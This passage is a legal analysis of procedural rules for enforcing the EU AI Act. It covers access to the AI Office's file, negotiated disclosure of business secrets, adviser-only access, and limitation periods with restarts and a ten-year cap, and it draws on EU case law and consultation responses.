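A company needs more than the documents the Commission chooses to cite, because the rest of the file may contain something that helps its defence. In *Solvay* (T-30/91), a 1995 case about soda ash, the General Court held that the Commission could not decide alone which documents were useful to the defence. In 2011, at the end of a later round of the dispute, the Court of Justice annulled a fine on Solvay because the Commission had lost part of its file. Nobody could show what the missing binders contained, but the Court would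 not assume that they would have been useless.

The effect of withholding a document depends on whether it helps or hurts the company's case. Under *Aalborg Portland* (2004), a cement cartel case, a company denied a favourable document only has to show that it could have used the document in its defence. If the Commission relied on an undisclosed document against the company, the company has to show that the result would have been different without that document. Withholding a safety test that a chatbot passed could therefore put a fine at risk more easily than withholding one that it failed.

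Other companies' secrets get into the file in several ways. A competitor may complain and attach its own research. If an online platform runs its assistant on a licensed model, the AI Office may collect the model maker's safety reports while investigating the platform. A business customer may hand over a contract that shows what it pays.

Some material is confidential for other reasons. Conversation logs contain personal data, and a whistleblower may need to stay anonymous. In *BPB Industries* (1995), the Court of Justice accepted that the Commission could withhold letters written by customers because a dominant plasterboard supplier might retaliate against them. Small companies that depend on a large AI provider could also fear retaliation.

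### What Article 75d grants

In Article 75d(2), the European Parliament and Council left the parties to settle the terms of access through "negotiated disclosure", subject to the protection of business secrets. If the parties disagree, the AI Office may set the terms by decision.

The term "negotiated disclosure" also appears in Article 79 of the DSA, but it comes from competition cases. In its 2011 notice on best practices, the Commission described it as a voluntary arrangement in which the accused company agreed with the owners of the documents that only a limited group of people would read them, and gave up its ordinary right of access to that extent. The AI Act makes this arrangement the standard way to get access to the file.

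Article 75d(2) does not specify who would negotiate. It could be the accused company and the AI Office, or the company and the owner of a document. But the wording suggests that someone should try to reach an agreement before the AI Office imposes terms. Under the model proceedings regulation, the Commission sets the terms by decision from the start, without a negotiation first. If the October draft did the same, a company could object that it never had a chance to negotiate.

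The right does not extend to "confidential information and internal documents" of the AI Office, the national authorities and the European AI Board, in which the member states are represented. This exclusion probably covers only these bodies' own confidential information. It could also be read to cover every confidential document in the file, including those from other companies, but that makes little sense because it would leave almost nothing to negotiate about.

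A company under investigation also could not read letters between the AI Office and national authorities. If a national authority formally asked the AI Office to investigate a chatbot, the company would probably never read the request. If the AI Office wanted to rely on facts from the request, it would have to set them out again in its preliminary findings. The same paragraph allows the AI Office to disclose and use any information "necessary to prove an infringement", so neither an authority nor a rival could keep decisive evidence out of a case just by calling it confidential.

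Access to reports by outside experts is less certain. The AI Office may hire experts to help it monitor AI systems, and Article 75d does not specify whether their work counts as an internal document. In competition cases, the Commission's 2005 notice on file access gives companies access to the results of a commissioned study, along with its terms of reference and methodology. The notice does not bind the AI Office in AI Act cases, but the same approach would be sensible for a test of a chatbot, because a failure rate is almost impossible to check without knowing the method.

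Complainants have no right to the file under Article 75d. Journalists and others can request documents under the EU's general law on public access, Regulation 1049/2001, but the Commission may refuse. In *EnBW* (2014), the Court of Justice let the Commission presume that releasing documents from a cartel file would cause harm. The Commission would probably ask for the same presumption in AI cases.

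### Does access come only through outside advisers?

Rijo reports that operators would get access to the file "only through outside advisers". For the model proceedings regulation, that description would be wrong. Article 8 of that regulation, which the European Commission adopted in July, has two levels:

| Reader | Documents cited in the preliminary findings | Other documents in the file |
|---|---|---|
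| The company's managers, engineers and in-house lawyers | Redacted copies | Only redacted versions that the Commission releases |
| Named outside advisers | Full text, with rare exceptions | Full text, with rare exceptions |

The October draft very likely gives the company redacted copies too. Rijo's line does not mention redacted copies, so it may describe only the full file. Article 75d(2) gives the right of access to operators, not to their advisers, so a rule that kept every cited document from the company would be hard to reconcile with it. The Commission has also used the same two levels of access for several years in its rules on large online platforms and gatekeepers.

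The history of the model rules supports the same conclusion. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission consultation closes on draft AI Act procedure rules*, the Commission's March draft already provided for "broader access" on terms set by the Commission. The Commission kept the two levels of access in the final text. It would need a good reason to give a chatbot's provider less access than the provider of the model inside it, especially when the same company makes both.

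### From the preliminary findings to the full file

The steps below are those of Article 8, which already applies to models. The October draft may differ in details.

**A company can see the file only after it receives the Commission's preliminary findings**, and it has to ask for access. A company that offers commitments before the findings does so without having seen the evidence against it. It can instead wait, read what it is allowed to read and then make an offer, but by then the AI Office will have done most of its work and may be less willing to settle.

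**The company receives all the documents mentioned in the findings.** They are redacted to protect secrets, which matters mainly for evidence from others, since the company's own documents are not secret from it.

Only a "limited number" of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may read the full file, and the accused company must give the Commission their names in advance. They cannot be company employees when the Commission sets the terms of disclosure, which excludes in-house lawyers. The Court of Justice also treated in-house lawyers differently in *Akzo Nobel* (2010), when it refused to protect their correspondence in competition investigations because they depend on their employer.

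The advisers accept terms of disclosure that bar them from sharing a document or its content with anyone who has not signed the terms, including their client. They may use the documents only in the same case or in related proceedings about the AI Act. A lawyer therefore cannot use them to defend the same company in a DSA case, even if that case concerns the same chatbot.

**The advisers read the file.** The Commission may give them electronic access or have them come to its premises, and it decides how long the access lasts. It could send most documents electronically but show source code only in a room in Brussels. In exceptional cases it may withhold a document from the advisers as well, or give them a redacted copy, if disclosure would harm the document's owner more than it would help the defence.

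Within one week of getting access, the advisers can ask the Commission to release a redacted version of a document that the company has not received, or to let additional outside experts read the file. They must give reasons. The Commission grants such requests only in exceptional cases, when the company cannot properly defend itself otherwise. It first asks the document's owner to agree. If the owner refuses, the Commission sets the terms itself.

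To avoid a disproportionate delay or burden, the Commission may also give access to redacted documents instead of opening the full file to advisers. This could suit a simple case with few secrets, but in a complicated one, nobody on the company's side could check what was under the redactions.

### Advisers who change jobs

Under Article 8, if an adviser goes to work for the accused company or for another company on the same markets, both the adviser and the accused company must promptly inform the Commission. This duty applies during the investigation and for three years after it. Article 8 does not prohibit advisers from taking any particular job afterwards.

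The adviser must also assure the Commission that they no longer have access to the confidential documents and will keep their contents secret. The regulation sets no end date for the promise of secrecy, so it continues after the three years.

These rules protect documents better than knowledge, because an expert who deletes a rival's test report still knows how the rival tests its products. The rules also leave a gap, because they exclude people who already work for the accused company but not those who already work for one of its other competitors. A consultant who tests chatbots for a third company could therefore qualify, unless the Commission excluded that person in the terms of disclosure.

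Article 8 sets no penalty for an adviser who breaks the terms. The owner of the secret could sue, and a bar association can discipline a lawyer, but many technical experts belong to no professional body with comparable powers. The Commission's most practical protection is probably its control over who gets access and how. For example, it could let experts view a document only in Brussels, which would prevent them from forwarding it by mistake.

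### How a document's owner claims secrecy

Article 9 of the model proceedings regulation lets the Commission ask the company or person that supplied a document to mark the passages it considers secret, justify the claim for each document or part of a document, and provide a redacted version with a short description of what was removed. If the company or person does not comply, the Commission may treat the information as not secret.

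The regulation does not define a business secret. Under *Bank Austria* (T-198/03), a 2006 General Court judgment about publishing a competition decision, information qualifies for protection if it meets three conditions:

- only a limited number of people know it;
- its disclosure could seriously harm the person who supplied it or a third party;
- the interests at stake deserve protection.

Confidentiality claims can weaken as information ages. In *Evonik Degussa* (2017), the Court of Justice held that information more than five years old has normally lost its secrecy, unless the owner shows that it is still essential to its commercial position. Five years is a long time for AI products. Test results from a chatbot retired three years ago may have little commercial value, but the presumption would not yet apply to them. A method for testing chatbots might stay valuable for much longer.

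The Commission can also reject a confidentiality claim because the information is not secret or because the need to disclose it outweighs the need to keep it secret. It must tell the owner, who has one week to object. If the owner objects, the Commission may still decide to disclose the information, but it must wait at least a week after notifying the owner of that decision. During this time, the owner can ask the General Court to stop the disclosure. The Court of Justice required such an opportunity in *AKZO Chemie* (1986), after the Commission had given a company's documents to a competitor before the company could go to court.

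The accused company's reply to the preliminary findings may be due before it receives a document its advisers have requested. Under the model proceedings regulation, the company has at least 21 days to reply. Suppose its advisers get the file a week after the findings arrive and take another week to request the release of a document. If the Commission then needs two more weeks to overcome the owner's objection, the company gets the document after 28 days, a week after the shortest possible deadline. It can ask for an extension, but only before the original deadline passes.

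Article 9 also treats people who supply documents voluntarily as having agreed to access under Article 8. A company has no duty to answer a simple request for information about an AI system, so its answer might count as voluntary. If the October draft includes the same rule, a cautious company might wait for a binding decision before handing over a sensitive report. It would gain little by waiting, because advisers could read the report in either case, but it would find it easier to object to wider disclosure. The Future of Life Institute broadly supports the draft's safeguards on file access but wants stronger protection for third parties that provide information.

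### A rival's test results as evidence

Suppose the AI Office suspects that a companion chatbot uses a banned technique to keep lonely teenagers paying. A rival company has tested its own chatbot and the suspect one in 2,000 simulated conversations. According to its internal report, the suspect chatbot pressured the user in 31% of them. The report also contains the rival's test prompts, the scores of a product it has not released yet, and the instructions for the program that graded the answers.

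The AI Office cites the 31% in its preliminary findings. The rival claims secrecy for the prompts, the grading instructions and the results for its own products. It must explain why each would be valuable to a competitor and provide a redacted version. Instead of the prompts, the accused company might see a note that the rival has removed 14 pages of test questions.

The accused company's engineers can read the 31% figure and the date of the test, but they cannot tell whether the prompts were realistic. The outside experts can, and they also discover that the rival tested the chatbot through an interface for software developers, without the filters that protect users of the app. The experts are not allowed to tell the engineers this, because the test settings are in a redacted passage.

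They ask the Commission to release the settings but not the prompts, a reasonable compromise because the settings reveal little about the rival's methods. If the Commission agrees and the rival does not object, the engineers can run their own conversations with and without the filters. If the rate falls from 31% to 6% with the filters on, the company has a real answer to the accusation, although the AI Office may still ask why it sold developers a version without them.

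The experts can put their criticism of the prompts in a confidential part of the company's reply, so the company would submit a defence it could not read in full. Space could also be tight, because observations on preliminary findings in model cases may not exceed 50 pages, a limit Digital Watch noted in the March draft. Annexes that contain only evidence do not count towards the limit, so a table of new test results could go in an annex, but a long argument about the rival's method probably could not.

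The AI Office can avoid much of this trouble by repeating the test on the public app with its own prompts. It could then show the company exactly how it ran the test. The rival's report would serve as a tip rather than as the main evidence, so the case would no longer depend on a competitor with an interest in the result.

### Can a company answer evidence its engineers may not see?

Outside experts can find errors in a test report, but they don't know the chatbot as well as the people who built it. An engineer might see at once that a strange answer came from a faulty update that lasted two days. An expert new to the case may not know about the update, and cannot describe the answer in enough detail to ask about it. The law firm CMS called the rights of defence in the March draft of the model rules "tightly structured" (*European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement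 Proceedings*, 2026).

The objection matters less when the evidence comes from the accused company. System instructions, conversation logs, release notes and internal emails would be central to most cases about chatbots, and the company's engineers can read all of them. The results of undercover tests by the AI Office need not contain anyone else's secrets either. The problem arises mostly with technical material from rivals, suppliers and customers.

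EU case law also limits the Commission's use of secret evidence. In *Hoffmann-La Roche* (1979), about the vitamin market, the Court of Justice held that the Commission may not use a document against a company if keeping it secret prevents the company from responding effectively. The AI Office would then have to disclose enough of the document for the company to respond, or not use it. But in *Varec* (2008), a dispute over a contract for tank tracks, the Court held that a party's right to know the evidence had to be balanced against its competitors' right to protect their secrets, so a company with a right to respond may not be entitled to see everything.

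*UPS* (C-265/17 P, decided in 2019) is closer to a dispute over AI tests because it involved a statistical model. The Commission had blocked UPS's purchase of the delivery company TNT, partly because of a forecast of the merger's effect on prices. It changed the model after its last exchange with UPS and did not show UPS the final version. The Court of Justice upheld the annulment of the Commission's decision. UPS had to show only that it might have defended itself better with access to the model, not that it would have won. A company could make the same argument if the AI Office changed how it graded a chatbot's answers without telling the company or its advisers.

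None of these judgments settles whether letting only outside advisers see technical evidence is enough. UPS complained that it had not seen the final model at all. If outside experts had examined that version, the Commission would have had a much better defence. A company would have a stronger case if its experts explained in writing that they needed a particular fact from its engineers and the Commission refused to let them ask.

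The 2016 Trade Secrets Directive gives the parties more access. A court hearing a case about stolen trade secrets may restrict who sees the evidence, but must allow at least one person from each party to see it, as well as the lawyers. That rule does not apply to Commission investigations, but it shows that EU lawmakers thought a secret could be protected even after someone at a competing company had seen it. The words "negotiated disclosure" in Article 75d would allow a similar arrangement if the document's owner agreed, such as letting one engineer who does not work on competing products see the document.

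The Commission has used adviser-only access to the full file since 2023, under Implementing Regulation 2023/814 for the DMA and Implementing Regulation 2023/1201 for the DSA. Article 8 of the model proceedings regulation closely follows both regulations. Companies have had more time than the short minimum deadlines suggest. The Commission sent Apple preliminary findings about its App Store rules in June 2024 and fined it under the DMA ten months later. It fined X under the DSA almost 17 months after sending preliminary findings.

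Those cases are only a partial guide to how the rules would work for AI. They mostly concerned publicly visible features that the companies had designed themselves, such as X's blue checkmarks, so the companies' own staff could answer most of the accusations. In a dispute about a rival's secret test, a company would have to rely more on the outside experts. Apple, Meta and X have all challenged their fines in court, and X alleges violations of its rights of defence, so the EU courts may have to rule on parts of this procedure before the AI Office fines anyone over an AI system.

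Large companies can afford several outside experts and will often have worked with them before. A start-up with 20 employees may have all its technical knowledge in-house and would have to pay outside experts to learn its product within weeks. The Commission could help such a company by pressing document owners to redact less, so that the company's own engineers could read more of the evidence at no extra cost.

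## Is the draft within the Commission's powers, and is it fair?

The Commission very probably has the power to decide which steps restart the five-year period and to cap the total at ten years, because the AI Act requires it to specify when the period is interrupted. A rule that pauses the period during court cases would be easier to challenge. Restarts are reasonably fair if the company is told of each step when it happens. They are hardest to defend if the AI Office can gain years by sending one informal letter just before the deadline.

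### What lawmakers left to the Commission

Under the original proposal, as outlined by the Council of the EU, the Commission would enforce the Act with the powers in the market surveillance regulation, "as specified in an implementing act". EU governments then wrote more of the detail into the law. By March 2026, their draft curbed the AI Office and set a time limit for fines, according to *EU govts closing in on AI law revision* (Bertuzzi, 2026). In the final amendment, the European Parliament and Council set the length and start of both limitation periods and left the rest to an implementing act.

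Under Article 75c(8), that act must "specify" the two periods, including when they are interrupted. Article 75d(3) allows it to cover the "practical arrangements" for access to the file and negotiated disclosure. Recital 33 describes the task a little more broadly, as "further defining the rules and the procedures concerning the application of limitation periods". A court can use a recital to help interpret an article, but the Commission cannot rely on a recital for a power that the article does not give it.

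### The Court's test for implementing acts

The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the Commission make two kinds of rules under an existing law. A delegated act (Article 290) may supplement or amend the law's non-essential parts, and the Parliament or the Council can block it. An implementing act (Article 291) may only set uniform conditions for applying the law, and neither institution can veto it. The October draft is an implementing act, so it has to stay closer to the AI Act's text than a delegated act would.

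The Court of Justice gives lawmakers some freedom to choose between delegated and implementing acts. In a 2014 case about biocides such as disinfectants and rat poison (C-427/12), lawmakers had told the Commission to set the fees for the European Chemicals Agency by implementing act. The Commission argued that this required a delegated act, but it lost because the law already contained the main principles for the fees and the Court would overturn the lawmakers' choice only for a manifest error.

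Later that year, the Court also rejected the Parliament's challenge to the Commission's rules for EURES, a network that helps people find jobs in other member states (C-65/13). It held that an implementing act must follow the essential general aims of the main law, be necessary or appropriate for implementing it, and not supplement or amend it, even on minor points.

The Court has applied the ban on supplementing the law leniently. *Fenix International* (2023) concerned the company behind OnlyFans. An implementing regulation presumed that a platform involved in an online sale was the seller for VAT purposes, so Fenix owed tax on everything its users paid, not only the 20% it kept. The Court found that this presumption clarified the VAT directive rather than supplemented it.

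### Restarts and the ten-year cap

The restarts have a firm legal basis, because the Act requires rules on interruption.

A company's best argument against the draft rules comes from *ACF Chemiefarma*, the quinine cartel case, where the Court said that the legislature should fix both the length of a limitation period and the detailed rules for applying it. In a 2012 case about border patrols at sea (C-355/10), the Court also held that rules belong in the law itself if they require political choices or interfere seriously with fundamental rights. A company could argue that this covers a list of steps that can double its exposure to a fine.

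The Commission would answer that lawmakers made the important choices when they set the time limit at five years, fixed its starting date and required some events to interrupt it. The Commission only had to name those events, and it could use other EU laws as models. This is the stronger argument, particularly since the Court looks only for manifest errors in the lawmakers' choice of an implementing act.

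The word "specify" could still limit how the Commission writes the list. The Commission's rules for AI models let "any action" for an investigation restart the time limit, but under Article 75c(8) the Commission is to specify "the circumstances" for AI systems. A company could reasonably argue that a catch-all formula does not specify anything. A closed list of six steps would avoid that dispute.

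The Act does not mention a cap, but without one the AI Office could restart the five-year period forever, which would defeat the purpose of a time limit. The cap is therefore at least an "appropriate" way of implementing the Act. One could object that the Commission has turned the lawmakers' five years into ten, but it is the restarts that extend the period, and the cap limits how far they can extend it.

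The Act contains no figure, so the Commission could have chosen a cap of eight or twelve years, though 20 would have been much harder to defend. It chose to double the basic period, as lawmakers have done in competition law and in the laws on digital services and markets.

Companies also have little reason to attack the cap, because they would face unlimited restarts if the Court annulled only the cap. But the Court would more likely treat the restarts and the cap as inseparable and annul both.

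### Pausing the period during court cases

A suspension rule would have a weaker legal basis because Article 75c(8) mentions only interruption. In the DSA and the DMA, lawmakers wrote a separate sentence to pause the time limit during litigation. A company could argue that they knew the difference and left suspension out of Article 75c(8) on purpose. It could also argue that a pause is too significant to count as a detail, since Intel's lawsuit stopped the time limit for 12 and a half years.

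The Commission would rely on the word "including" and on recital 33, because a rule on what happens during a lawsuit concerns "the application of limitation periods". It could also reply that without the pause, Intel could have escaped any fine.

The Commission would probably win this dispute, though that is less certain than on restarts. The dispute would arise only after the Court had annulled a first fine and the AI Office wanted to impose another, so it may not reach a judge before the 2030s. Lawmakers could remove the doubt by adding one sentence to Article 75c(8).

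### Rules on the file and on deadlines

The rules on file access raise a smaller question about the Commission's mandate, because an implementing regulation that skipped the negotiation in Article 75d would arguably amend the Act. The Commission can avoid this by letting the company comment on draft terms before deciding.

The consultation page, which Rijo quotes, also lists "procedural safeguards" among the draft's subjects. Neither Article 75c(8) nor Article 75d(3) clearly lets the Commission set, for example, a minimum time for answering preliminary findings. But a company is unlikely to sue over a rule that gives it more time, and the AI Office can grant longer deadlines in individual cases anyway.

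### How a challenge would reach the Court

A member state or the Parliament could challenge the final regulation within a little over two months of its publication. A company would normally have to wait until the AI Office fined it and then argue that the fine rested on an unlawful rule. If it got the restart rules annulled that way, any fine imposed more than five years after the breach ended would also be invalid.

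The model proceedings regulation is easier to challenge on this point than the October draft, because Article 101 of the Act does not mention limitation periods. But a provider that got the regulation's limitation rules annulled would lose its only fixed time limit.

CCIA Europe (2026), which represents computer, communications and internet companies, has already accused the Commission of exceeding its mandate in that regulation. It objected to a power to order urgent interim measures against an AI model. It argued that the Act and the market surveillance regulation allow such measures only against AI systems, and that an implementing regulation cannot add to the powers in the law it implements. The Commission kept the interim measures in the final text. It has a much better answer to the same objection for time limits on AI systems, because of Article 75c(8).

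### Should the AI Office control its own deadline?

The AI Office decides when to take a step that restarts the period, and it benefits from the restart. The Commission has been in the same position in competition cases since 1974, but there the Council wrote the list of steps. For AI systems, the Commission writes the list itself. It therefore benefits from its own rule, which is a fair reason to want a short, closed list.

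One safeguard is the *CMA CGM* judgment, under which a request sent only to gain time does not restart the period. Another is Article 75a(3) of the Act, which requires the AI Office to state the purpose of every request for information and send a copy to the national authority where the company or its representative is based. A dated copy outside the Commission makes it hard to dispute later when the request was sent or what it was for. But the copy does not prevent the AI Office from asking a genuine but minor question at a convenient moment.

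Restarting the time limit is most troubling for simple requests. If they restart it, one letter sent in its last month could give the AI Office almost five more years, even if no official looked at the case again for three of them. The final regulation could count only binding requests, or count a simple request only if the AI Office opened an investigation within a year. But counting only binding requests would encourage the AI Office to start with those, and companies can be fined for ignoring them. Some companies might prefer to receive a simple request and accept the longer time limit.

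### What happens to the evidence after ten years?

By the time the cap expires, the company may have retired the product, deleted the logs and lost the staff who designed it. The AI Office has to prove the breach, so missing records often weaken its case too. But some defences depend on evidence that only the company had. Under the ban on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images, for instance, a provider can defend itself by showing that its safeguards were reasonable. In recital 12, lawmakers tie reasonableness partly to the "state-of-the-art" at the time, and in 2037 it would be difficult to reconstruct what a good image filter could do in 2027.

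The Act solves this only in part. Providers of high-risk systems must keep their technical documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, but the minimum for automatic logs is generally six months. Even the ten years can end too early, because the cap runs from the end of the breach. A provider that launched a hiring tool in 2028 and ended a breach in 2033 could discard the documents in 2038 and still face a fine until 2043. An ordinary chatbot usually isn't high-risk, so its provider has no such duty, and data protection law discourages it from storing users' conversations just in case.

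Restarts cause only part of this problem. If the AI Office first contacts a company four years and 11 months after a breach, the evidence from those years may already be gone, even under a strict five-year limit. The restart adds later years, but by then the company knows about the case and can keep the evidence that is left. Notice matters because a restart that the company doesn't know about would give the AI Office more time while the company continued to delete records it might need.

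### The case for restarts

In *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, Uuk (2026) supports restarts because they deter breaches and make complex investigations possible. He was writing about AI models, but cases about AI systems can be just as technical. But the Commission has finished most of its recent digital cases in less than five years, so restarts matter mainly for breaches discovered years after they ended.

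Restarts also make delay less attractive to companies. Refusing to answer a binding request is risky, but a company can legally delay by asking for extensions or disputing which passages in thousands of documents are secret. If the five-year limit never restarted, each month of delay would bring the company closer to escaping a fine. Restarts remove almost all of that benefit until the cap is near.

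Restarts do not help if a company hides a breach from everyone outside it for five years after the breach ends, because the period has then expired. Starting the period when the authority discovers the breach would deal with concealment better, but it would leave companies with much less certainty, and the Commission could not do it without a change to the Act.

The cap is the main reason not to fear endless cases, though it offers less protection if court proceedings suspend it. That suspension begins only when a company challenges a decision in court, and a company contesting a large fine should expect the case to remain open.

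On balance, the restarts are justified for steps that a company receives in writing and that move a real investigation forward. A restart is hardest to defend when a simple request triggers it in the last weeks of the period, and the final regulation could exclude that case without weakening the AI Office much.

### What the duty to act within a reasonable time adds

Article 41 of the Charter, the source of the right to see the file, also requires EU institutions to handle people's affairs "within a reasonable time". A court can therefore review how quickly the AI Office worked, even if the limitation period has not expired. An investigation that finished in year eight might be reasonable if officials had been testing a difficult system throughout, and unreasonable if they had left the file untouched for four years.

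The remedy for excessive delay is weak, however. In a case about Dutch wholesalers of electrical fittings (C-105/04 P and C-113/04 P, decided in 2006), the Commission took more than eight years from the complaint to the decision. It admitted that this was too long and took €100,000 off each of two fines in the millions. The Court of Justice upheld the fines, because excessive delay leads to annulment only if it harmed the company's defence, and the companies had not shown specifically how it had. An AI company that said its engineers had left would also have to explain what they could have told it and why nobody else could.

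The judgment also helps companies, because the Court took into account the time before the formal accusation. Delay in that phase can make the accusation harder to answer. A company that received a simple request in 2031 and preliminary findings in 2036 could therefore complain about all five years.

Delay can also reduce a fine without cancelling it. In 2019, after the EU courts had annulled two earlier decisions, the Commission fined five Italian makers of reinforcing steel for a cartel that had ended in 2000. It halved the fines because the case had taken so long. The General Court upheld the new decision in 2022.

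The duty to avoid unreasonable delay cannot replace a limitation period, because no company can predict the day on which a delay becomes unreasonable. In *CMA CGM*, the General Court held that where a law has a complete set of limitation rules, a company cannot escape a fine merely by arguing that the Commission waited too long to act. So the duty mostly protects a company's ability to defend itself and puts some pressure on the AI Office to keep working.

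Staffing probably matters as much, because an understaffed AI Office would need to restart the time limit more often. In recital 29 of the 2026 amendment, lawmakers call for enough money and permanent specialists for the Office to do its work "within reasonable timeframes".

### Who responded, and what they asked for

In the Future of Life Institute's response to the October draft, published on 19 November, Uuk and Eliška Andrš broadly support the draft and ask for stronger protection for third parties that give the Commission information.

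Uuk pointed out in an April response to the draft rules for models that a small company that builds its product on another company's model may have good evidence of a breach but depend on that model to stay in business. If it complains, the model's provider could charge it more, give it worse access or cut it off. Uuk asked the Commission to keep a complainant's identity confidential by default and to reveal it only after a reasoned decision that weighed both sides' interests. The same risk exists for systems, since a firm that sells through a large platform could face retaliation for reporting the platform's chatbot.

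The institute also wants "equal procedural treatment regarding time limits". This might mean equal deadlines for the accused company and for others in the same case, or equal treatment of systems and models. A company accused over its model has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings, while the general minimum for a company accused over a system, such as a chatbot, is 10 working days, or about two weeks. It is hard to see why the chatbot's provider should need less time, especially when both cases are against the same company.

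Industry's position on restarts is clearest in CCIA Europe's April response about models. It asked for three changes:

- the period should pause and then continue, instead of starting again;
- only the steps on the list should count, not "any action" by the Commission;
- the ten-year maximum should be absolute.

For AI systems, the Commission probably could not grant the first request, because Article 75c(8) requires interruptions, and a pause is a suspension, not an interruption. The second request is reasonable. A cap with no exceptions would give companies certainty, but it would also reward those that could keep a case in court past the tenth year.

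BSA (2026), a software industry association whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, was more concerned about how companies defend themselves. It noted that the model draft allowed only written replies, with no oral hearing or independent hearing officer, although both are standard in competition cases. Oral hearings would be useful for AI systems too, because officials and engineers could settle some disputes about how a chatbot works more quickly in person, with the product in front of them, than through 50-page submissions.

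AI & Partners, a business association in the Netherlands, responded on the day the March draft came out, according to PPC Land (2026). It objected that a provider could not contest the Commission's terms for accessing its model before having to comply, and cited the Charter's right to an effective remedy.

### What changed after the March consultation

A draft like this can change before it is adopted. The Commission accepted several requests for changes to its March 2026 draft on cases about AI models, though usually only in part, before adopting the regulation in July.

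| Subject | March draft | July regulation | What respondents wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to answer preliminary findings | 14 days | 21 days | CCIA Europe: four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases |
| Records of the Commission's access to a model | Provider may have to "disable and remove" logging | Provider may have to disable logging | CCIA Europe and BSA: delete the rule |
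| Extent of access to a model | Long list of possible kinds of access | Similar list, but access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation" | BSA: only necessary and proportionate access |
| Outside experts' interests | No declaration required | Declaration required | Uuk: public declarations covering three years |
| Provider's doubts about an expert | No formal way to object | Provider may submit reasoned observations | CCIA Europe: a formal right to object |
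| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | Those words are gone, but the list of grounds is still open | CCIA Europe: only for significant new evidence |
| Live data sharing | Commission chooses the method | Commission may first invite the provider's suggestions | CCIA Europe: delete the rule or consult the provider |

The responses may not explain all of these changes, because a committee of member state officials also examined the text. Some changes favoured the Commission. For instance, the July regulation added a duty for providers not to impede an evaluation through technical or other constraints.

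On time limits, the final regulation keeps the March draft's five-year period, the four examples of steps that restart it, the ten-year cap and the suspension during court cases. It also keeps the phrase "any action", despite CCIA Europe's objection, as well as the 50-page limit and the one-week deadline for objecting to the disclosure of a secret. The Commission did not add an oral hearing or Uuk's rule on complainants' identities.

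If the Commission treats the October draft the same way, it is more likely to lengthen a deadline or add a safeguard than to drop the restarts. The most likely change is a longer deadline for answering preliminary findings. The Commission has already accepted that 14 days were too few for a company defending a model, and 10 working days for a company defending a chatbot is about the same length of time.
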